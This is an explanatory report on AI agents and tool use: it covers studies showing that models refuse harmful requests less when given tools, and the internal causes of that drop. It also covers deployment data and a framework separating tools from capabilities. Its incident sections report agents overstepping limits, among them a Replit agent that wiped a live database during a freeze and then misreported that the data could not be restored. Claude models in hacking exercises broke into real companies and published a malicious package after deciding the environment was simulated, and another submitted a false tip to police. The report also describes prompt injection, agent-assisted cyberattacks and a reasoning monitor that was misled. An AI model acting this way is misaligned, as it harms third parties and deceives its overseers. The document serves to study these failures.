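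A written refusal is even less informative in small models. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a harmful request, a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their tool calls. Their training still had some effect, since they called the tool less often for harmful requests than when asked only to summarise the same page, which they nearly always did. Three closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) called it for 21% to 44% of harmful requests and 93% to 99% of the matching harmless ones.

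Counting only the tool calls can also mislead. Mistral-7B fetched the page for just 7.8% of the harmful requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. A fair test has to score both the model's text and its tool calls.

### The same request in both settings

Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment made tools available in every run, so it cannot show whether the tools caused the behaviour. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat with tool use directly. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law and gave them to five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected health data or left out a required approval. When the models had tools, they made unsafe calls for between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the harmful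 requests they refused in chat.

Qwen's refusals in chat only weakly predicted what it would do with tools. It made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and on about 62% of those it had not, calculated from the published rates. Chat refusals were a better predictor for Llama 3.1 70B, where the corresponding figures are 23% and about 48%. Command R's low figure partly reflects that it used tools less often in general. It called one for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

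The main weakness of this comparison is that the prompts differ between settings. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the others tell the model to use a particular one. The 10% to 52% figure therefore combines the effect of having a tool with the effect of being told to use it. Wording matters, because a system prompt with safety reminders lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

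Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested eleven models that read images, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without tools, keeping the requests and scoring the same. A typical request showed someone picking a pocket and asked "How can I do this?" With tools, the model could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it before answering. An AI judge decided whether the final answer was a refusal. The rate of failure to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by 5.7 points on average, with increases ranging from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Changing the structure of the prompts made little difference for the closed models, whose average rise was 3.8 points with minimal prompts and 4.2 with more structured ones.

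Takehi and colleagues ran the best controlled of these comparisons and found that using tools makes models slightly more likely to give harmful advice. The choice of model mattered more than the tools in this experiment. GPT-5.4 and both Claude models failed less often with tools than any of the open models did without them. But the tools only inspected a picture, and the harmful output was still advice for a person to read, so the experiment leaves open how much more readily models with tools would take harmful actions themselves.

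In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) turned a chat assistant into an agent in stages. They gave eight open models the same AgentHarm tasks and changed only the instructions and tools. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused. In the third column, the model can see the tools but is told to reply in words.

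| Model | Plain chat | Told to act as an agent, no tools | Tools visible | Told to make the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
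| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Refusal rates were an average of 39 points lower when models were told to make the tool call than in plain chat. Making the tools visible accounted for about 16 of those points, while telling the model to act as an agent made almost no difference. Refusal fell by 23 points in another version that kept the system prompt's instruction to call tools but also asked for a reply in words. Larger models were not reliably safer. The drop was smaller for the larger Llama model than for the smaller one, but greater for the larger Qwen and Gemma models.

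The scoring method changes when the tools are introduced. In the first two conditions, an AI judge read the reply. In the others, Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether the model had called the functions that the harmful task needed. Under this check, a model could give harmful advice in words and still count as refusing, which would make the drop look smaller. The drop would look larger if a model counted as complying because it began with an innocent-looking search, which might also happen.

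One model's refusal rate on the same benchmark can vary widely with the set-up. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.9% of AgentHarm requests as an agent, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues found 9.6%. The earlier group scored refusals with an AI judge and used a special prompt because the model struggled to write valid tool calls. A refusal rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, harness, prompt and scoring rule, and the direction of change within each experiment is much better evidence than the rate itself.

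### Why tools weaken refusal

Several groups have looked for the cause inside open models, whose internal activity researchers can measure. As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average these points over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

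*r* = *μ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>

The result is called the refusal direction because, in earlier experiments, pushing a model's activity along it made the model refuse, and removing it made the model comply. A new request gets a score for how far its point lies along this direction.

Researchers use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

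In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method to argue that models refuse less as agents mainly because of the tool schema's format. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. They then added the parts of an agent's input one at a time and measured the AUROC with a refusal direction taken from chat.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
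|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With an agent role and tool-use instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool schemas as well | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| With the same tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| With schemas full of meaningless words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Adding the schemas caused the largest loss. Describing the same tools in ordinary text, without the brackets and type labels, restored the separation to about its earlier level. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense barely helped. A chat prompt padded to the same length scored 0.916 for Llama, so length does not explain the loss. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to treat a schema as a cue to act.

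They also built a safeguard based on this idea. The model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and the agent receives the usual schemas only if the request passes. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that made the same judgement with the schemas in place did worse, so the format seems to affect behaviour as well as the internal measurements.

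However, the AUROC figures probably overstate the damage. Pan and colleagues took the direction from chat, so it fits an agent's activity less well. When they took a new direction from agent inputs, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.834. About half of Llama's apparent loss therefore came from using the chat direction on agent inputs.

This helps to reconcile their results with those of Rodríguez and colleagues, who found that the difference between harmful and harmless requests is easy to detect inside the model in both settings. On their account, the model still detects the harm but has a higher threshold for refusing when it uses tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores each request from 0 to 10 for harm, and refuses at 3 or above in chat but only at 7 or above with tools. It would refuse a request that scored 5 in chat but carry it out as an agent, even though the score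 was the same.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the two settings rely on partly different neurons. In seven models, disabling the neurons most involved in representing harm in one setting damaged that setting's representation more than disabling the other setting's neurons did. This could explain why training in conversation only partly carries over to tool use. On balance, the evidence favours a higher threshold for refusal over a failure to recognise harm, and the format of the tool schemas may account for much of the increase. Both groups found the change as soon as the tools appeared in the model's input, before any tool had run.

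Gupta and colleagues found that the refusal signal helps predict which runs will go wrong but accounts for only part of the problem. With tools available, activity along the refusal direction fell in four of their five models, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. To test how much the signal explains, they reset it to its level in chat. This prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, and only a minority in most models. It usually worked by stopping the model from calling any tool, and rarely by making the call safer. Strengthening the signal further almost eliminated unsafe calls, but only at levels that also suppressed legitimate tool use or degraded the model's writing. Removing the direction altogether made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often rather than less.

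When Nawal and colleagues trained small models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, some of them also made fewer harmful tool calls and remained willing to use tools for legitimate requests. This is further evidence that refusing in words and refusing to act are connected, but the harmful calls that remained suggest that they are not the same thing.

All of this concerns the model's first decision. Takehi and colleagues suggest that failures later in a run happen because the original request gets buried under tool results. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that refuses early would be expected to make fewer tool calls anyway. More convincingly, failures fell by 7.6% on average when they repeated the original request and image just before the final answer. But the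 content of the results seems to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one.

Takehi and colleagues also found that 52% of successful refusals began by describing the image when the models had tools, compared with about a fifth when they didn't. This suggests that models with tools were concentrating more on what they had observed than on whether to help. Chiang and colleagues saw something similar when they built a web agent piece by piece. Clear refusals fell by 20 percentage points when the agent chose its actions one at a time, and by another 20 when it could see web pages and its own past actions. But each condition had only 30 runs, so each drop amounts to six runs.

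### Current frontier models

Nearly all the evidence about internal causes comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers cannot examine closed models in the same way. The behavioural comparisons include more capable models, but developers have since replaced even the newest of these, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The drop from GPT-4o's 62-point gap in 2024 to GPT-5.4's 2.3-point gap in 2026 is not good evidence that OpenAI has almost solved the problem, because the first figure comes from tasks in a browser and the second from questions about pictures. It is fairer to compare successive models within Takehi and colleagues' experiment. The gap was 5.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it was 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for its successor, but both changes are within the margin of error. For the open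 Kimi models, the gap grew from 2.7 points to 10.4 from one version to the next. Between two Qwen models it shrank from 8.4 points to 3.2, mainly because the newer one refused much less often without tools, so a narrower gap can mean that the chat assistant has become less safe.

Refusal rates for the latest models acting as agents are more encouraging. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in small teams with a scripted colleague who kept pressing for an unsafe shortcut or asked the model to go along with a falsified result. GPT-6 Astra resisted the pressure in 97% of tests, Gemini 4 Argon in 98% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 95%, and all three reported the misconduct every time. Two other leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, passed at least 93% of both kinds of test. Some open models did far worse. OpenAI's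 gpt-oss-120b, for example, resisted unsafe pressure in 59% of tests and reported misconduct in 38%.

These tests ran over several rounds, and code checked the outcome, so the models had to do more than write a refusal. The results are encouraging evidence that current frontier models can keep acting safely under pressure. But they don't measure the gap between refusing in conversation and refusing to act, because Wu and colleagues did not also give the models the same requests as chat assistants. The tests also differ from a user asking for help with a crime, since the model has a legitimate job and only its colleague is behaving badly. Frontier models probably refuse plainly harmful tasks far more often than the agents of 2024 did, but these experiments don't show whether they refuse as reliably with tools as without them. To find out, researchers would need to give models the same requests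 in both settings, include tools that can change things, and score both what the models write and which tool calls they make.

The high scores also depended on the model facing only one difficult colleague. In larger teams, collective pressure led models to approve more unsafe actions, and they failed to report some misconduct because they had not inspected the work thoroughly enough to find it. Better refusal training could help models resist the pressure, but it would do little about misconduct they don't notice.

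## What deployed agents do and what has gone wrong

Refusal tests show how agents behave in situations that researchers have designed. Ordinary use is harder to study because most agents run inside companies whose records outsiders can't see. Researchers have studied it by counting the tools that developers publish for agents and by sampling the tool calls that pass through a provider's servers. The results suggest that agents are making more changes to the outside world, most of them minor. Neither method records what goes wrong, so evidence of harm comes from reports of individual incidents.

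### What agents are equipped to do

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All the tools use the MCP standard and come from 19,388 servers listed on two public sites. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools, such as search engines, read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse data or ideas. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with Claude's label 81% of the time, so a fair number of the labels are debatable.

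Perception tools made up 51% of the tools on offer, and action tools made up 36%. But developers downloaded action tools more, and action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most of the recent growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer.

Stein measured use by installations, based on monthly download counts from two software package registries, NPM and PyPI. Stein could match these counts to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The counts apply to whole servers, so Stein assumed that each installation used every tool on the server once. If a calendar server has one tool that reads appointments and three that add, move or delete them, each installation counts as one perception use and three action uses, even if the agent only reads the calendar. The 65% therefore depends partly on how developers group tools into servers.

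A download also doesn't show how often, if ever, an agent called the tool. The counts leave out tools that companies build for themselves, remote servers, and the ready-made connectors in products such as the Claude app. Stein warns that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software and IT tools account for 90% of the downloads. On Smithery, one of the two sites, they account for 80% of recorded uses, which include uses of remote servers.

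The starting figure is the least certain because downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in little more than a year, so the early shares are based on very few downloads. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the research, puts the first share at 24%. The direction of change is more certain, since the action share also rose among tools released by registered companies, from 21% to 71%.

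Most action tools support moderate-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Stein judged the stakes from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, money and reputations. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle the less critical tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is an exception, with more action tools than expected for its stakes. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the newer ones handle cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse.

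### How closely people supervise them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude, and used Claude to classify each call from its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

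Waghmare and Sufi, by contrast, put 21.5% of the tools they examined in their least reversible class. The definitions differ, and this figure counts tools rather than calls to them. An agent that repairs software may read and edit files a hundred times for every message it sends, so tools with irreversible effects can be common even if agents rarely call them.

The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. The percentage also gives the most weight to agents that make long series of calls. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo. The share of agents that do something irreversible at some point is probably much higher than 0.8%.

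The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a customer may review an agent's work in ways Anthropic can't observe. Anthropic also can't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, and believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

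People were less involved in complex work, playing some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this increase as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

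Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds before it stops, but the longest turns are changing faster. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, so these figures probably understate how long agents now work alone.

### A deleted database

One well-documented incident is enough to show that an agent can cause a certain kind of harm, but not how often this happens, because hardly anyone counts the runs in which nothing went wrong and companies choose which failures to disclose. Incident reports are more useful for working out whether the tool, the permissions, the environment or the model's judgement allowed the harm.

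In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without approval, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data.

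If the same model had been a chat assistant, it might have suggested the same command, but Lemkin would have had to run it on a live database despite having ordered a freeze. Someone who relies on AI to write code might have pasted it in without understanding it, but most people would at least have wondered why a frozen project needed a new command.

The agent showed poor judgement, but it could change the live database only because its account still had permission to write to it. The freeze was just an instruction in the agent's input. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which removes that permission, and began work on a planning mode in which the agent can converse but has no tools.

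The agent's false statement about the rollback posed a more lasting danger than the deletion itself. The deletion was reversible, but it would have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent. A chat assistant could have made the same false statement to someone who had deleted a database by accident.

Stein notes that agents in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes this to their tools for irreversible actions. The access those tools had also mattered. Replit's agent needed a database tool to do its job, but not one that worked on the live data during a freeze.

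### Real systems treated as a simulation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, and the company reported a fourth in September.

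All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Companies run these exercises to find out what a model can do before they release it, and they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. No prompt listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

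| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
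| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then entered a security company's database | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application after failing to reach its intended target | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 went furthest. Early in its run it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and therefore "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that this wasn't the real internet, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that checks new software for malicious code. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further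 into its systems.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed that everything around them was simulated. By September it had changed its mind and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The revised account is based on experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it had seen. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same tool results one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence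 in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish its task.

This is more convincing than the July explanation, but the model's beliefs still mattered, since unambiguous evidence did stop it. Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target in the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A list of permitted targets in the prompt might have prevented that incident.

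A chat assistant could have proposed the same steps, but a human tester would have had to carry them out. Anthropic observes that a person would probably have realized, from the lengths Mythos 5 went to, that this was no longer an exercise. Opening an account with a public software library, for example, is hard to mistake for part of a closed simulation.

The models had the same kind of tool access that they routinely use in harmless exercises. The incidents were possible because the machines were online, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if they had been offline as intended. Once the machines were online, the outcome depended on the model's judgement. The research model decided to stop, but that offers limited reassurance because it continued the attack in most reruns from points in the same transcript.

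Monitoring could have provided another check. In later tests, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released Anthropic model, would have blocked the three cases that Anthropic studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

### Two very different rates

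Anthropic counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, which is rare in incident reports. It first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six that reached real systems without authorisation, or about one in 23,500. It missed another, which it discovered in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

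AISI's tests of Mythos 5 showed a far higher rate. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. Digital Trends reported that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online personas to get malicious code into a real software project.

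The two rates differ by a factor of about 5,000, mainly because they measure different things. Anthropic's count includes only break-ins, and it covers several models and a great many exercises, including runs that may never have touched the internet. AISI gave one model a hacking task, turned off the model's safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, which was AISI's usual practice at the time. AISI's figure is the better guide to what Mythos 5 does in that situation. It also shows that such behavior can occur without a misconfigured test.

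In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet. Neither rate applies to ordinary use. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything. That seems reasonable, although its testing before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

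### A false tip to the police

An agent can also cause trouble on a public website without hacking anything. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips from the public, which Claude filled in and submitted.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote to police, "I may have information regarding this case," and falsely claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The police system marked the message as spam, and it never reached a homicide investigator.

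By submitting the text, the agent gave a false witness statement in a murder case. A chat assistant given the same assignment might have written the same words, but they would have been sample text for a form, harmless unless someone copied them into the site.

Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. With better judgement, Claude would still have refrained from submitting a made-up witness statement, which could waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. But the permissions allowed the submission, and a rule in the harness blocking all submissions would have prevented it without relying on the model to judge what was destructive. The exercise could also have used a copy of the page with no connection to the police.

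This kind of gap is easy to leave with browser tools, because a tool that lets an agent read a page usually also lets it click the buttons. In Stein's data, 94% of downloads of servers for general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, involved some ability to act.

Nobody was watching when Claude sent the tip, and a spam filter blocked it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone knew that a machine had written it.

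The tip was one of several cases. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that a Claude model also submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before sending them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a flaw in its software, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the break-ins. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. The police department is an exception because it spoke publicly. Anthropic has since cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

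### Agents in the hands of attackers

In all these cases, the people running the agent wanted it to stay within limits, but other people use agents to cause harm deliberately. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. The attackers had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each campaign. The model also exaggerated its successes, so the attackers still had to check its results.

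With a chat assistant, the same attackers could have got useful advice and code, but they would have had to run every command, read every result and decide what to try next for each target. The agent did most of this work. Skilled attackers probably gained less in ability than in the number of organisations they could attack at once.

Tool restrictions, permission limits and sandboxes offer little protection here, because the attacker controls the agent's setup. The remaining protections are the model's refusal, the provider's ability to notice the activity and close the account, and the victim's own defences. Refusal failed in this case because the attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work. The provider did eventually notice the activity. Detection is easier when agents run on a company's servers, because thousands of tool calls leave a more revealing record than a few questions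 about hacking.

Attackers can also turn someone else's agent against its owner. Stein cites cases of criminals manipulating agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Here too, the possible harm depends on what the owner lets the agent do. An agent that reads strangers' messages but can't move money may be deceived into giving its owner a false report, but it can't empty the owner's account.

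Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. Many kinds of misuse need no tools. A chat assistant can write a convincing scam message or a hundred political posts, and the user only has to send them. Tools matter most when the work takes many small steps that depend on the results of earlier ones, as in hacking.

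These reports cover only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own service, so a rise in reported cases may reflect better detection as well as more attacks. A fall might mean only that attackers have moved elsewhere, such as to open models on their own computers, where their use leaves no record with any provider.

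## What is a tool and what is a capability?

The Replit agent that wiped a live database and the Claude models that broke into real companies used tools that agents use every day without harm. They did damage because of what they could reach with those tools and what their accounts let them change. A list of an agent's tools therefore doesn't show what the agent can do, and anyone assessing agents needs a separate word for that. The usual word is "capability", but it has other meanings, and many authors also use it for the tools themselves.

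Khoo and colleagues clearly distinguished tools from capabilities in the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which they published in December 2025 for Singapore's GovTech to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their agents. Their definitions work well, although their list of capabilities doesn't always follow them.

### An action and the means to do it

The framework divides an agentic system into components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. The design covers how several agents work together, what access each has and how people monitor them. Capabilities are actions that the system "can autonomously execute over the tools and resources it has access to", such as running code or searching the internet.

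A bash terminal is a tool, and code execution is a capability it can give an agent. A developer installs the tool, but the capability depends on the whole system, so the agent can lose it and still have the tool. In GovTech's examples, an agent with a terminal can't execute code if it lacks permission to run commands, and an agent with a search service can't search without a network connection.

"Permission" here has to mean a limit that software enforces. Replit's agent could still alter the live database after being told to change nothing. If Replit had withdrawn write access, the same model with the same database tool would have lost that capability.

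The word "autonomously" is harder to apply. Suppose an agent can run any command, but a person has to approve each one. Under a strict reading of the definition, the agent would not have the code execution capability, because it can't run code by itself. Khoo and colleagues explicitly require the absence of human oversight for only one capability, official communication, which covers messages an agent sends on an organisation's behalf.

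Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) avoids the difficulty by using two measures in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent's "action-space" is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. The agent that needs approval for every command has a large action-space and little autonomy. This description is more informative than saying only that the agent lacks code execution, because users often switch approval off, so the agent could easily gain it.

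According to GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, a system also has every capability that any of its agents has. Suppose a company gives one agent access to its email inbox and another access to its payment account. Neither agent can both read a stranger's message and send money, but the system can. If the agents pass each other information, an instruction injected in an email might trigger a payment.

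### Several tools for one action, several actions from one tool

Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyse capabilities because tools and capabilities don't match one to one. Google SERP, Serper, SerpAPI and the Perplexity Search API are different tools that give an agent the same capability, searching the web. A single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, gives an agent many capabilities, including reading proposed changes and saving new code.

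The table applies the framework's categories to an agent with a search service, a GitHub connection and a bash terminal.

| Capability | Search service | GitHub connection | Bash terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet and search access** | Yes | Only within GitHub | Yes, with a network connection |
| **File and data management** | No | Yes, in repositories it can change | Yes |
| **Other programmatic interfaces**, such as sending code to a remote repository | No | Yes | Yes, with a network connection and credentials |
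| **Code execution** | No | Only if the repository runs code automatically after a change | Yes |
| **System management** | No | Only if the account can change settings or access | Yes, as far as the account allows |

Removing one tool may leave a capability intact. If a developer disconnects the search service to keep the agent off the web, the agent can still fetch web pages through the terminal. The system loses the capability only when none of its remaining tools provides it. A developer can also remove a capability by restricting a tool instead of removing it. For example, once the search service is disconnected, cutting the terminal's network connection ends web access but leaves the terminal available for other work.

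The terminal is a better example than the GitHub connection of a single tool with many uses, because the model only has to write a different command to do something else with it. The GitHub connection is an MCP server, and the servers that Stein studied offered about nine tools each on average. Reading a proposed change and saving code may therefore be different tools, in which case much of what the model can do with GitHub comes from having many tools.

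Stein distinguishes narrow-purpose action tools from general-purpose ones, which give an agent access to an unconstrained environment and let it act there. General-purpose tools expand an agent's capabilities the most. A list of an agent's tools is therefore a fairly good guide to its capabilities when the tools are narrow, but a poor one when they include a terminal or a browser.

### Risks of the tool and risks of the action

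The draft risk register in Khoo and colleagues' paper contains 46 risks, of which 18 come from components and design and 28 from particular capabilities. GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* calls the component and design risks "baseline" risks because they apply to all agentic systems, whereas a capability risk applies only to systems with that capability.

Four of the 18 concern tools:

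- weak checks on who is calling the tool and what they may do
- no limits on which functions each agent may use
- tampering by an attacker, known as tool poisoning
- failure to check the inputs that the agent sends

The risks specific to code execution are that the agent may run code that is faulty or inefficient, or code that is malicious or open to attack.

One way to tell tool risks from capability risks is to imagine replacing the tool with a well-made one that does the same job. Suppose a poisoned search server copies an agent's queries to an attacker. Replacing it with a safe server would remove that danger, and the agent could still search. But if an agent writes code that deletes the wrong folder, replacing its bash terminal with a Python interpreter doesn't help, because either one can run code that deletes the folder.

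The same test works for cases discussed earlier. The duplicate charges after a lost confirmation were largely a fault of the tool, since a better-designed payment service would have prevented them. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a risk of the action, because it would have been just as false if Claude had submitted it with another browser tool.

Tools and capabilities also need different controls. For tools, Khoo and colleagues recommend using only MCP servers from verified developers, testing unfamiliar ones in a sandbox and giving credentials the narrowest scope. For code execution, they recommend reviewing and scanning code before it runs, and running it in an isolated environment with network access blocked by default. A developer needs both sets of controls because even a secure terminal will run harmful code.

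Prompt injection is harder to classify. GovTech lists it with weak authentication and rogue MCP tools as a risk that all tools share, while the register puts it under web access, computer use and file management. The register's placement is mostly better because the injected text is in a stranger's page or file. Another search service could return that text just as easily, and a simple calculator would never encounter it. But an attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's own description, and replacing that tool does remove the danger.

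The two Singapore frameworks also classify mistakes in choosing tools differently. IMDA discusses them under the tools component, with examples such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or calling the right one with the wrong input. Khoo and colleagues put them under a capability called "tool use". Poor tool descriptions can make such mistakes more likely, but the model makes them, which raises the question of whether choosing a tool is a capability.

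### Planning, talking and choosing tools

The framework's list contains 13 capabilities in three groups:

- **Cognitive:** planning and goal management, agent delegation, and tool use.
- **Interaction:** natural language communication, multimodal understanding and generation (working with images, audio and video), official communication, business transactions, internet and search access, computer use, and other programmatic interfaces.
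- **Operational:** code execution, file and data management, and system management.

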